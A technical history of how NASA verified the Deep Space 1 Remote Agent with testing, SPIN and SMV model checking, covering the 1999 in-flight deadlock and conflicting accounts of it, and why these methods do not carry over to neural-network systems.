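# Verifying symbolic autonomous agents, and why the methods did not carry over to learned systems

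## Symbolic agents and the methods used to verify them

A symbolic agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by reasoning over explicit models, rules and goals that people have written down. Verifying such a system means establishing that it meets a precise statement of what it must and must not do. This became a practical problem in the 1990s, when NASA began to move decisions from control rooms on Earth to software aboard spacecraft. Researchers borrowed methods from the study of computer hardware and of programs that do several things at once. These methods need written models or rules to analyse. Many autonomous systems now get their behaviour from neural networks, which engineers fit to data, and researchers dispute how much of the older work still applies to them.

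### The Remote Agent

Much of the early work at NASA concerned the Remote Agent, which flew on the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Spacecraft of that time executed sequences of time-stamped commands. A large operations team wrote each sequence and made sure it respected every known constraint, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues). Except during a few critical manoeuvres, a spacecraft with a fault usually had to wait for the ground team to resolve it. Billion-dollar missions such as Cassini kept ground crews of 100 to 300 people, according to *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998).

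Operators gave the Remote Agent goals instead of commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two for the flight: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most twelve hours. Three components turned these goals into commands.

The planner took the goals and the spacecraft's current condition and searched for a schedule of activities. It used a domain model, a written description of the spacecraft's possible activities and the constraints among them. For example, the spacecraft had to photograph asteroids to work out its orbit. The model required the camera to point at the asteroid throughout, so the planner added a turn if the spacecraft was facing elsewhere. The model also forbade taking pictures while the engine was thrusting. A plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on the flight processor. The finished plan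 left some slack in the timing.

The executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity into smaller steps, mostly by following procedures programmers had written in a scripting language, and sent the commands to the ordinary flight software. For example, it turned "Take navigation images" into a series of snapshots and a continuous check that the camera stayed on.

The diagnosis engine, Livingstone, received a copy of each command and the sensor readings, which other software had already reduced to coarse values such as "high", "low" and "nominal". Livingstone predicted what the sensors should show using its own domain model, which described how each piece of hardware behaves when it works and when it fails. If the readings differed from the prediction, it searched for the most likely combination of faults that would explain them. For example, if the executive had commanded a switch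 off and the sensor still measured a current of 0.3 amps, the reading would become "not zero", the diagnosis would be that the switch was still on, and the proposed repair would be to send the command again.

If the repair worked, the executive continued the plan. If every repair failed, it discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby mode and sent the planner a description of the new situation, including the broken device. The planner then built a plan that did not use that device. All communication between the Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft went through a small manager program in the flight software, and a single command from the ground or the on-board fault protection could switch the whole agent off.

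### Why testing fell short

Testers can connect a rig to a conventional controller's command channel and try each command sequence before it is used in flight. The Remote Agent takes a goal as input and generates the command sequence itself, possibly in response to an unexpected fault, so the sequence may never have been run before. In *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) concluded that testing every path through the program, the practice for ordinary flight software, was not feasible for the Remote Agent.

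Livingstone's model of Deep Space 1 included twelve power switches, each with seven possible modes, so the switches alone had about 14 billion possible combinations. The team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the project's most realistic testbeds, so they ran most of their tests on faster simulators, including a large suite for the planner. They chose these tests as variations on the scenario they expected to fly.

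Concurrency made testing even harder. The executive ran several threads, meaning streams of instructions that take turns on the processor, and the order of the turns can change from one run to the next. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, so a tester who supplies the same inputs twice may get two different executions. The NASA computer scientist Charles Pecheur pointed out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that a successful test does not guarantee correct behaviour even in the scenario tested. On Deep Space 1, two threads of the executive blocked each other in flight, which had not happened in thousands of runs on the ground.

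Bernard and colleagues argued that the agent posed no new kind of risk, because conventional fault protection and attitude control also command a spacecraft without an operator, and engineers come to trust those systems by testing them. Testing is a reasonable basis for trusting behaviour close to what the tests have sampled, but it gives much less assurance against an error that occurs only under one rare ordering of threads.

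### A valve and its specifications

Instead of sampling runs, one can describe all of them mathematically and reason about the description. This description is usually a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more initial states, and a rule that determines which states can follow which. Each state assigns a value to every variable in the description. For hardware that can break, *Transition system models*, a set of University of Washington course slides, separates the single nominal transition, which occurs when everything works, from the failure transitions.

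The researchers who built and checked Livingstone used a propellant valve as an example. The valve has four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. At each step it receives the command "open", the command "close" or no command. Nothing flows when the valve is closed or stuck closed, and whatever flows in flows out when it is open or stuck open.

| Mode now | Next mode after "open" | Next mode after "close" | Next mode after no command | Next mode if it fails |
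|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | Closed | Closed | Stuck open or stuck closed |
| Open | Open | Closed | Open | Stuck open or stuck closed |
| Stuck open | Stuck open | Stuck open | Stuck open | Stuck closed |
| Stuck closed | Stuck closed | Stuck closed | Stuck closed | Stuck open |

The last column follows a convention that Pecheur and Simmons describe in *From Livingstone to SMV*. A component can enter any of its failure modes from any mode, at any step, whatever the command. In this version, no command frees a stuck valve. Livingstone also attached a probability to each failure so that it could look for the most likely explanation first. The table leaves probabilities out because the check below must allow for every possible failure.

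A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Since most such statements concern the order of events, researchers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it for systems that keep running and reacting to their surroundings, as Manolios and Trefler note. One specification that Pecheur and Simmons wrote for a valve reads, slightly simplified:

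AG (not broken → EF flow = high)

AG means "on every run, at every moment", and EF means "on some run from here, eventually". So the formula means that from any state in which nothing has broken, some run eventually reaches a high flow.

Leslie Lamport, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), divided the properties one must prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that two processes never use the same resource at once. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that a process that locks a resource eventually releases it.

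A finite recording can prove that a system violated a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment. It can't prove that a system violated a liveness property such as "the process eventually releases the lock", because the release might come a second after the recording ends. Engineers often solve this problem by adding a deadline. "The process releases the lock within 30 milliseconds" is a safety property, so timing the process can reveal a violation.

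### Three ways to check

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of the specification. The program starts from the initial states and applies the transition rule repeatedly, recording the states it has visited so that it does not explore them again. If it finds a violation, it outputs the run that led there, called a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding one, the model satisfies the specification.

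One safety property for the valve is that nothing flows one step after a "close" command. The valve starts closed. If it works correctly when it receives the command, it stays closed and nothing flows. But it may also fail at that step, and in one of the two possible failures it is stuck open and propellant flows through. The search therefore ends after a single step with the counterexample "closed, command close, stuck open".

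The property asked too much of hardware that can break. A weaker version is that one step after a "close" command, nothing flows unless the valve is stuck open. Now the search has to go all the way. One step from the start can lead to any of the four modes, so all four are reachable, and "close" has to be tried in each:

- From closed, the next mode is closed, stuck open or stuck closed.
- From open, it is again closed, stuck open or stuck closed.
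- From stuck open, it is stuck open or, after a further failure, stuck closed.
- From stuck closed, it is stuck closed or, after a further failure, stuck open.

That makes ten outcomes. In four of them the valve is stuck open, which is an exception the property allows. In the other six the valve is closed or stuck closed, so nothing flows. Checking these ten cases is therefore enough to show that the property holds for any sequence of commands and failures, however long.

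In real systems, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, as the switches on Deep Space 1 showed. Someone usually has to prepare an abstraction, a smaller model that leaves out detail so that the search can finish. A proof about this model may not hold for the real system. For example, the table above does not include a valve that leaks while closed, so the proof does not cover that fault. If the search finds a counterexample, engineers can compare it with the design to see whether the fault is real. For this reason, some researchers treat model checking mainly as a way to find faults, and Pecheur thought it best to use it alongside testing.

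Runtime verification checks one actual run against a specification, either while it happens or afterwards from a log. It needs only the specification and a record of events, with no model of the agent's internals and no search. For the valve, a monitor that receives the commands and the flow readings can raise an alarm whenever propellant is still flowing one step after "close". Pecheur describes an early case in which a group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory loaded about 60 logs from Remote Agent tests into a database and wrote the mission's operating rules as queries. Each query took around two minutes. The group found no violations in those runs, but this does not rule out violations in other runs.

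A safety kernel is a small, trusted component that all dangerous commands must pass through and that can block them. It saves work because engineers can verify the kernel thoroughly and leave the large, complicated planner unverified. In *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2020) developed something close to this, a "telecommand verifier" that checks aboard the satellite whether a sequence of instructions is safe to execute. Because a kernel can only block commands, it can prevent a valve from being opened at the wrong moment but cannot free a stuck valve. It also doesn't help ensure liveness, the property that the system eventually does what it is meant to do. A kernel that blocked every command would let no dangerous ones through, but it would also prevent the mission from achieving anything.

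### How a neural network differs

Each row of the valve table is a claim that a propulsion engineer can read and dispute, and that a translator program can turn into the input language of a model checker. A neural network could be trained to do the same job, recognising a stuck valve from sensor readings. Its behaviour would depend on numerical weights, perhaps millions of them, which a training procedure had adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with the file could print the weights, but none of them is the rule that a closed valve lets nothing through. The network may not contain that rule at all, and may only tend to answer as if it did.

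Pecheur anticipated the difficulty in his slides *Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems*, where he put neural networks among the continuous models that would require "new mathematics". He also listed systems that have finished learning separately from systems that keep learning in use. If a system keeps learning, a proof completed before launch may no longer apply to its controller. He tentatively suggested verifying each change on board before it takes effect, but doubted that a spacecraft would have enough time and memory to do so.

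## Model checking the Remote Agent's executive, and its deadlock in flight

In April and May 1997, two years before the Remote Agent flew, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of its executive with SPIN, a model checker Gerard Holzmann designed for concurrent systems. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe this study in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, along with a second one that the group carried out in the days after the executive froze in space. The error that froze it had the same form as one SPIN had found in 1997 in a different part of the code.

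### The lock table and its daemon

The executive had three layers. At the bottom, a set of core services ran tasks side by side, like a small operating system. Above them were the modules that stepped through plans, and at the top were the task programs for this mission. The programmers worked in Lisp, extended with ESL, a language developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Lowry, Havelund and Penix (1997), in *Verification and validation of AI systems that control deep-space spacecraft*, set out to verify both the core services and the task programs. Their study covered a subset of the core services.

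A task aboard a spacecraft often needs some condition to hold while it runs. Taking pictures, for example, requires the camera to be on. Another task may need the camera off, so the executive kept a lock table to prevent conflicts. A task had to lock a condition in the table before trying to achieve it. Once the task had achieved the condition, a flag in the table recorded this.

A condition can also fail after a task has achieved it, for example if the camera loses power. The executive therefore kept a database of the conditions that currently held on board. If the lock table listed "camera on" as locked and achieved but the database no longer contained it, the condition had failed, and every task that relied on it had to stop.

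A background thread, or daemon, looked for these mismatches. Any change to the lock table or the database woke it. It compared the two, started a recovery if they disagreed, and went back to sleep.

### Building the model by hand

SPIN cannot read Lisp, so the Ames group had to abstract the program and translate it into PROMELA, SPIN's own modeling language. In PROMELA, each thread becomes a separate process that shares variables with the others or sends them messages.

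The group kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and limited the model to a few tasks and conditions. This reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of PROMELA. The work took about twelve person-weeks over six calendar weeks. Much of that time went into the translation, because Lisp has many constructs that PROMELA lacks.

Nobody proved that the smaller model preserved the errors of the original Lisp program, so the group may have removed faulty code when simplifying it. But every error that SPIN found in the model was also in the Lisp program.

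### Two properties and five errors

Havelund and his colleagues checked two properties. The first, which they called the release property, is that a task releases all its locks before it terminates. To check it, they ended each task with an assertion, which is a statement that must be true whenever the program reaches it.

The second was the abort property. If the database and an entry in the lock table disagree, every task that relies on the lock must eventually terminate, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it. Slightly reworded, the formula was:

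[] (condition broken → <> tasks informed)

Here [] means "always" and <> means "eventually", and the formula has to hold on every run. The group called the state in which the tasks have actually terminated "informed".

The release property is a safety property and the abort property is a liveness property. A log cannot prove a violation of the abort property, but a model checker can, because the model has a finite number of states. An infinite run of the model must revisit a state, so SPIN can present the violation as a finite run that ends in a loop.

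To find such a run, SPIN negates the formula and turns the result into a Büchi automaton, a machine that accepts certain infinite runs. This one accepts exactly the runs in which a condition breaks and the tasks never terminate. SPIN then combines the automaton with the model and searches for a run that both allow, which would be a counterexample.

At each step of the search, SPIN tries every thread that could run next. If two threads each change a variable that the other never touches, the result is the same whichever goes first, so SPIN can skip one of the two orders. This technique, called partial-order reduction, helped keep the search small. The versions of the model had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN searched each version completely in 0.5 to 20 seconds, using 2 to 7 megabytes of memory. The checking took about a week in all, compared with twelve person-weeks for building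 the model.

The group found five errors:

| What went wrong | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| A task could terminate without releasing a lock | 1 |
| A condition could break without the affected tasks being stopped | 3 |
| Some code ran twice instead of once, which wasted time but did no harm | 1 |

The error in releasing locks arose from the executive's protection against broken conditions. If a condition that a task relied on broke, the daemon could interrupt the task at any moment. The programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would still run the code that released its locks, but they had not protected that code from interruption. If the daemon interrupted a task while it was releasing a lock, the task terminated and the lock stayed in the table.

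The Remote Agent's programmers said the study found errors they would probably have missed otherwise, including one that revealed a major design flaw. Testing found far more errors. Havelund and colleagues put the number at 100 to 200 over 18 months, while Nayak and colleagues counted over 800 in six months of tests on the cheaper simulators. But four of the five errors SPIN found depended on threads interleaving in an unexpected order.

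### The missed wake-up

One of the three errors that violated the abort property was in the daemon. The programmers had realised that if the daemon simply went to sleep after comparing the lock table with the database, it would miss any event that had occurred during the comparison. They therefore gave each type of event a counter, which went up by one whenever the event occurred. Before going to sleep, the daemon added up the counters for the lock table and the database. If the total differed from the one it had stored earlier, it stored the new total and checked again.

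This left a gap between looking at the counters and going to sleep. Suppose the stored total is 7 and an imaging task has locked "camera on":

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no mismatch.
2. It adds up the counters and gets 7 again, so the next instruction will put it to sleep.
3. Before that instruction runs, the scheduler switches to another thread. The camera loses power, the database changes and the total rises to 8. The executive signals the event to every thread that is waiting for it, but the daemon is not waiting yet.
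4. The scheduler switches back to the daemon. It has already passed the test of the counters, so it goes to sleep.
5. The camera is off, and the imaging task continues as if it were on. If no later event wakes the daemon, nothing ever stops the task.

The group proposed putting the test and the move into sleep inside one critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler may not switch to another thread. Step 3 then cannot happen between the test and the sleep. If an event comes before the test, it raises the total to 8 and the daemon checks again. If it comes after the critical section, the daemon is already asleep and the signal wakes it.

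The gap is only a few instructions long, so an event rarely occurs in it during a test. SPIN's search covers this case because it explores a switch to another thread at every point, including this one.

### The flight of May 1999

The team originally planned a cautious 12-hour run, without onboard planning or use of the ion engine, followed by a six-day run. The mission's managers did not want the agent to switch the camera off, because that would affect its temperature, and they needed only about 12 hours of thrust before an asteroid encounter in July 1999, so the team compressed the six-day run into two days. Then an unrelated fault on the spacecraft on 6 May took about a week to resolve, and the managers took back another week to prepare for the encounter. This left one week for the experiment, so the team skipped the 12-hour run.

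The Remote Agent took control at 11:04 on the morning of Monday 17 May, Pacific time. Almost immediately, the team saw that the planner was backtracking (undoing earlier choices and trying others) much more than it had in a rehearsal on the ground the day before. The conditions were supposed to be practically identical. The team's display plotted how deep the planner was in its search against how many possibilities it had tried, and in the rehearsal the plot had followed a nearly straight diagonal, which indicated steady progress. Prolonged backtracking was a sign that the planner might not finish in the time allowed.

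The planner still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues traced the difference to a file listing the asteroids to photograph, which was not the same on the spacecraft as on the testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. The team counted this as a demonstration that the planner could cope with late changes to its goals, though it was only one mild change. It also showed how easily a test that looks identical to the flight can differ from it.

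The agent then dealt with a simulated failure of the camera's power switch, made a new plan, turned the spacecraft towards the asteroids, took pictures and started the ion engine. At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, some 20 hours after the start, the team realised that the agent had not switched the engine off when it should have. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The rest of the agent was still running, and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team sent the executive low-level commands to gather information and then ended the run, with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met.

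By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two threads of the executive exchanged signals, and the code in which one of them waited was missing a critical section. That thread checked an event counter for a new signal and found none. The other thread sent its signal after this check but before the first thread went to sleep, so the first thread missed the signal and went to sleep.

In the 1997 daemon, a later event from elsewhere could have fixed the problem. In this code, only the second thread could send the signal the first was waiting for, and by then the second was waiting for a signal from the first. The threads were deadlocked, meaning that neither could ever continue.

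The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed, according to Havelund and colleagues. In a 1999 JPL press release, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the NASA computer scientist Nicola Muscettola put the number of runs on the ground at about 3,000 and credited the Remote Agent with providing a list of possible reasons for the bug. The technical papers instead describe engineers reading the agent's telemetry and querying the executive by command. Livingstone diagnosed hardware faults, which did not include the missing critical section in the executive.

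The team wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought the team had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in a short run. The project had treated changes cautiously for months, since each correction altered a program that had already gone through several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them. The experiment's own review board rejected six of the last ten changes it considered, preferring to fly with a known bug and choose scenarios that would avoid it.

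So the agent flew again on Friday 21 May with the error still in it. The team had designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives and tested it overnight in about ten hours. They also prepared a procedure in case the deadlock came back.

The deadlock did not come back, but another fault occurred when the agent tried to start the ion engine. A message about the engine's state got lost between the flight software and the manager program that passed messages to the agent. Without confirmation that the engine had changed state, the executive stopped the start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues considered the correct response to the information it had. From then on the agent's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. By luck this did no harm, and the agent completed the rest of the scenario, including three more simulated failures. The team counted all the objectives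 as met.

Bernard and colleagues reported that nobody had determined why the message disappeared. The team had known that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages, but had considered the solution, resending each reading at regular intervals, beyond the scope of the experiment. Model checking would not automatically have exposed the weakness, because the search covers lost messages only if the person who builds the model includes them.

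### Java PathFinder and the weekend search

After the 1997 study, the Ames group wanted to reduce the weeks of manual translation, so it spent eight months developing Java PathFinder. The tool translated a substantial subset of Java, a widely used language with built-in threads, into PROMELA so that SPIN could search it. Programmers could add assertions or temporal logic formulas to their programs, but the tool looked for deadlocks even without them. The group had applied it to several programs, including a 1,500-line game server and two NASA communication protocols.

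The group heard on the Tuesday that something had gone wrong aboard Deep Space 1, and offered to help. On Friday morning the Remote Agent team sent the executive's source code and challenged the group to see how long formal methods would take to find the error. The group knew only that the failure had something to do with an exchange of signals between a planner process and an executive process, and that the Remote Agent team had already identified the cause.

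They called their attempt a "clean room" experiment, because they had no contact with the people who had debugged the agent. They gave themselves until Monday, when those people would return from mission control, and split into two groups:

- On Friday afternoon, the first group began reading the code. It picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious, without being sure that they contained the error.
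- On Saturday afternoon, it handed these lines to the second group and explained how they worked, but did not say which part it suspected.
- By Sunday morning, the second group had written a small Java model of the suspicious code. Java PathFinder translated it, and SPIN reported a deadlock.

The deadlock was the one that had occurred in flight five days earlier. The model consisted mainly of two tasks and the events through which they woke each other. The real program's event counters could grow without limit, which would have made the number of states infinite, so the group made each counter run from 0 to 2 and then return to 0.

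People in both groups recognised the pattern from the daemon of 1997, which narrowed the search to a small piece of code. The weekend therefore did not test whether a model checker could find an error in the whole executive unaided. Once the groups suspected where the error was, the modelling took only about two hours. SPIN then confirmed the suspicion by finding a specific order of steps that led to the deadlock. The new tool saved less work than it might have, because the executive was in Lisp and the group still had to rewrite the code in Java by hand.

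The earlier study missed the error because the faulty code was written after the study ended. Havelund and colleagues explained that nobody extended the study to the rest of the executive because its purpose was to evaluate model checking, and the group had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole Remote Agent. The agent's formal qualification for flight relied on conventional testing. The people who wrote the new code repeated a mistake that the 1997 study had already identified, and no one ran a search that would have caught it.

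### Ron Garret's account

Ron Garret, who designed ESL and was then called Erann Gat, told the story differently more than twenty years later in *LISP in Space*, an interview with the podcast host Adam Gordon Bell. Garret had designed the language so that programs written in it could not contain race conditions or deadlocks, and he recalled that there was a formal proof of this. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs. A programmer Garret had hired could not get the behaviour he needed from those constructs, so he called a lower-level Lisp function, which bypassed the protection and made the deadlock possible. Garret blamed himself because he had never made it clear that the programmer must not do this.

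None of the papers from 1999 and 2000 mentions a bypassed language. They give the cause as a missing critical section, which is compatible with Garret's version, since the language was supposed to provide that protection automatically. One detail in the code that Havelund and colleagues published is at most suggestive evidence for his version. The faulty loop reads the event counter under the name "esl::event-count". In Lisp, a double colon lets a program use names inside a package that its designer has not made available for outside use, but it also works for names that the designer has made available.

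The proof is harder to reconcile with the record. The only formal analysis of the executive that Havelund and colleagues report from before the flight is the SPIN study, and it did not prove that ESL programs were free of deadlocks. It checked two properties of the lock table in a simplified model with a few tasks. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, 2001) reports that the errors found were in the implementation of ESL itself. One was the missed wake-up. Havelund and colleagues thank Garret for his responses to their error reports, so he knew of these errors at the time. He may have been thinking of the model after the programmers had corrected the errors, or of another analysis that these papers do not cover. Either way, using only the language's own constructs would not have been enough to rule out deadlock as long as those constructs contained the same mistake.

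The accounts also differ on how the first run ended:

| | Papers from 1999 and 2000 | Garret |
|---|---|---|
| How the team investigated | Sent low-level commands to the executive to gather information | Asked the running Lisp system which processes were waiting, and for what |
| What happened to the blocked run | The team stopped it | The team freed it by sending the missing event by hand, and it continued |
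| How the agent met its remaining objectives | In a new six-hour run on Friday | By continuing the original scenario |
| The error in the code | The team wrote a patch but did not send it | The team debugged and fixed it during the flight |

The claim in the last row comes from Garret's 2002 essay *Lisping at JPL*. Both versions could be partly true. The team may have sent an event to free the executive while investigating on Tuesday, then stopped the run anyway. The fix Garret describes could also have been restarting a blocked thread by hand. But his account leaves out the second run, which both technical reports and the press release describe. It is also hard to see why the team would have designed a new scenario overnight if the old one had continued to the end.

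The papers are more reliable on the sequence of events, since the team wrote them within about a year of the flight. Garret's memory is unreliable on at least one detail. He put the spacecraft 100 million miles away in his essay, 60 million in a 2012 talk (*The Remote Agent Experiment*), and 150 million in the interview. But Garret was in a position to know why the programmer wrote the code as he did, and the papers offer no competing explanation.

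### What the searches relied on

Both searches started from source code that people could read and discuss. The behaviour that mattered depended on a few explicit items, such as lock table entries and event counters, so the modellers could keep these and discard the rest. Two of the executive's programmers, Ron Keesing and Barney Pell, also explained parts of the code and suggested properties to check. A deadlock is wrong in almost any program, so the weekend search needed no further specification. But the rule that a task must release its locks is specific to the executive, and SPIN could not have derived it from the code.

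The searches also relied on human judgement about what to leave out of the model. In 1997 the modellers simplified the program before they knew which properties they would check, and Havelund and colleagues themselves found it interesting that such an improvised approach had been so effective. It was good enough for finding errors, but showing that a program has none requires a guarantee that the model includes everything the program can do.

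The group developed a second tool to provide this guarantee for Java programs. A user names the variables to remove and the facts about them that matter. In the code from the flight, the only fact that matters about an event counter is whether it equals the value that the waiting task has stored. The tool replaces the unlimited counters with a set of true-or-false variables, including one for "the two values are equal". When the program adds one to the event counter, a theorem prover works out how each variable changes. For example, if the two values were equal before, they are now different. If the theorem prover cannot determine a variable's new value, the new model allows both possibilities, so that the search does not miss anything. As a result, the model may also allow runs that the real program does not, and a user who names the wrong facts gets a model too crude to be useful.

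The group ran this tool successfully on the Java version of the flight code. But a person had written that version by hand from the Lisp original, and no tool checked that the two matched.

The models were also limited by their size. The 1997 model covered one service of one component, and the weekend model covered two tasks. The Remote Agent team argued in the *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report*, a later edition of their account, that this need not be an obstacle if engineers choose the right parts to verify. The team had selected its tests to exercise the domain models, and had tested the general-purpose programs that used them only as a side effect. That had seemed reasonable because old code that has worked with many models is likely to be robust, but the deadlock was in newer code. The team concluded that it would have been much better to formally verify the logic of the general-purpose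 programs, especially where several threads run at once. This is expensive, but those programs stay the same between missions, so several missions could share the cost.

The argument assumes that the programs stay the same. SPIN's results from 1997 applied to the code as it stood that spring, so they could not cover a loop that a programmer added later. To keep such a result valid, someone has to update the model and repeat the search whenever the relevant code changes. The 20-second search would have been easy to repeat, but building the model had taken twelve person-weeks.

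## Checking planners, diagnosis models and belief-based agents

The Remote Agent's planner and its diagnosis system, Livingstone, each combined a reasoning engine with a domain model. The engine was a general program that searched for a plan or a diagnosis and could have worked on any spacecraft. Engineers had written the model specifically for Deep Space 1. Pecheur and Simmons proposed verifying the two separately. The engine changes little between missions, so its designers can verify it once, and everyone else can trust it as C programmers trust their compiler. Mistakes are most likely in the model, which is different for every application, so Pecheur and Simmons took Livingstone's engine as given and checked its models.

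This division of labour requires an engine that is already stable, and the planner's engine on Deep Space 1 was not yet stable. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) sorted 193 of the planner's bugs by type in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*. The engine accounted for 57 of them, more than any other category. The deadlock that stopped the executive in flight was also in general-purpose code.

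Even a correct engine with a correct model can give a bad result. Planning and diagnosis are both searches, and the engine has to finish in time. A planner can run out of time even though a valid plan exists. Livingstone has settings that limit how many possible explanations it returns and how unlikely they may be, so it can stop before it reaches the right one. Checking the domain model alone does not show how the engine will search it. Diagnosis can also fail because the sensors do not provide enough information to tell two faults apart.

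### Translating Livingstone models for a model checker

A Livingstone model was already a transition system, much like the valve table earlier in this report. SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University, takes almost the same kind of description as input. Pecheur and Simmons could therefore automate the translation, a step that had taken much of the twelve person-weeks spent modelling the executive. Their program, about 4,000 lines long, translated the model and the properties into SMV's language and any counterexample back into the engineers' terms. Nobody had to simplify the model first, because Livingstone's models used only coarse values.

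SPIN visits states one at a time, while SMV works with whole sets of states, each described by a logical condition. For example, the condition "the first switch is on" picks out about two billion of the 14 billion combinations of Deep Space 1's power switches, and SMV can handle all two billion in one operation. It stores each condition in a compact form called a binary decision diagram. The diagram's size depends on how complicated the condition is, not directly on how many states satisfy it. In the worst case, the diagrams still grow exponentially.

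Livingstone models suited this method well because any component can fail at any step, so a huge number of states can follow each state, but few sequences are long. Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant that would make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. One version of the model had about 10^50 states, all within three steps of the start, and SMV processed it in under a minute.

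Searching these models for deadlocks would have been pointless, since a component that can always fail can always do something. Pecheur and Simmons looked instead for mistakes that people tend to make when they write a model as a collection of separate rules:

- **Contradictory rules.** Suppose one rule opens a closed valve on the command "open", and another keeps it closed whenever the tank pressure is low. If the command comes when the pressure is low, the valve has to be open and closed at once.
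- **Missing rules.** In some situation, no rule determines the component's next mode.
- **Unreachable modes.** The model includes a mode, but no sequence of commands and failures leads to it.

The translator could generate these checks automatically, so engineers did not need to write temporal logic. Users could also write their own properties, for example that the plant can recover from a failure. They could restrict a property to likely failures because the translator turned each failure's probability into a whole number. A failure with a one in a thousand chance became 3, and one with a one in ten thousand chance became 4. Adding these gives 7, meaning the chance that both failures occur is roughly one in ten million.

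The checks found several minor bugs in the Deep Space 1 model, which ran to several thousand lines, that extensive testing had missed. Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan report in *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems* that the checks found more serious bugs in models of two mobile robots, including contradictory rules and unreachable modes. Nobody had tested the robot models extensively, so the comparison suggests that model checking is most useful early, as a low-effort way to find mistakes that testers would otherwise spend time on.

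The tool still required some expertise. In *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, Pecheur described a steep learning curve for the Kennedy developer who ran the checks. A counterexample also lists the states that lead to a violation but does not show which detail in them caused it.

Simmons and colleagues stated that they checked only whether a model was internally correct. A consistent and complete model can still describe a valve that differs from the real one. Checking the model against the hardware was a separate problem, which they considered poorly understood.

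A model checker can, however, determine whether the sensors provide enough information for a diagnosis. Pecheur and two colleagues took two copies of a Livingstone model, gave them the same commands and required their sensor readings to agree. The model checker then looked for a run in which one copy had a fault that the other did not. For example, a working valve that is closed and a valve that is stuck closed are indistinguishable until someone sends the command "open", because nothing flows through either. If the search finds two states that remain indistinguishable when the difference matters, no diagnosis engine could tell them apart, and the engineers need another sensor. The method analysed large models of space vehicles within seconds.

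### Livingstone PathFinder

One has to run the engine to find out what it does with a model. Lindsey and Pecheur's *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder* described a tool that combines testing with a model checker's systematic search. The tool ran the real Livingstone program against a simulated spacecraft. A user wrote a script of commands and possible faults, leaving some choices open, such as which of three faults occurs and when. The tool tried one choice, compared Livingstone's diagnosis with the faults it had injected, then returned to a saved state and tried the next.

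The test case was a model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle, with 535 components and around 10^55 states. The larger script covered 10,216 states, at about 51 a minute. The search was exhaustive within the script, but the script included only a tiny sample of what could happen to the vehicle.

It was hard to define a wrong diagnosis. Lindsey and Pecheur first counted an error whenever none of Livingstone's candidate explanations matched the injected faults exactly. This produced 9,621 errors, all but 137 of them trivial. A stuck valve usually has no visible effect until someone tries to move it, so Livingstone correctly reported nothing unusual. They then counted an error only if every candidate included a fault that had not occurred. This left five errors, all genuine. But under this rule, a report that nothing is wrong always passes, even when Livingstone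 has missed a dangerous fault.

In one of the five cases, a valve that feeds helium into a propellant tank stayed open after a command to close. Livingstone produced five explanations, none of which was that the valve had stuck open. Four were that the valve's position sensor had failed, at different times, and the fifth was an unknown fault. Specialists traced the error to the probabilities in the model and corrected it by adjusting them. Checking for contradictory rules or unreachable modes would not have revealed this error, because the rules could still be consistent. The project's own 30 test scenarios had not revealed any error of this kind either.

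The tool also exposed an error in the engine. When Livingstone returned to a saved state, it did not restore all of its internal data, and its later diagnoses were wrong. Its developers fixed this in a new release.

The simulated spacecraft was a second copy of Livingstone running the same model. This took little work to set up, and it isolated errors in the search because the model was assumed to be perfect. But it could not reveal differences between the model and the real propulsion system, which Lindsey and Pecheur called a main source of problems in such applications. They were studying how to connect an independent simulator from NASA's Johnson Space Center.

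### Checking a planner's domain model

Smith and colleagues distinguished two ways a planner can fail. It can produce an incorrect plan, or no plan in the time allowed. Model checking a domain model addresses the first. The model determines which activities can follow or overlap each other, so a model checker can treat every sequence the model permits as a run. If an engineer specifies that the spacecraft never takes pictures while the engine is thrusting, a counterexample is a plan that the model permits but the engineer does not want. The same search can also find useful plans. If the engineer specifies that the goals can never be reached, any counterexample is a plan that reaches them.

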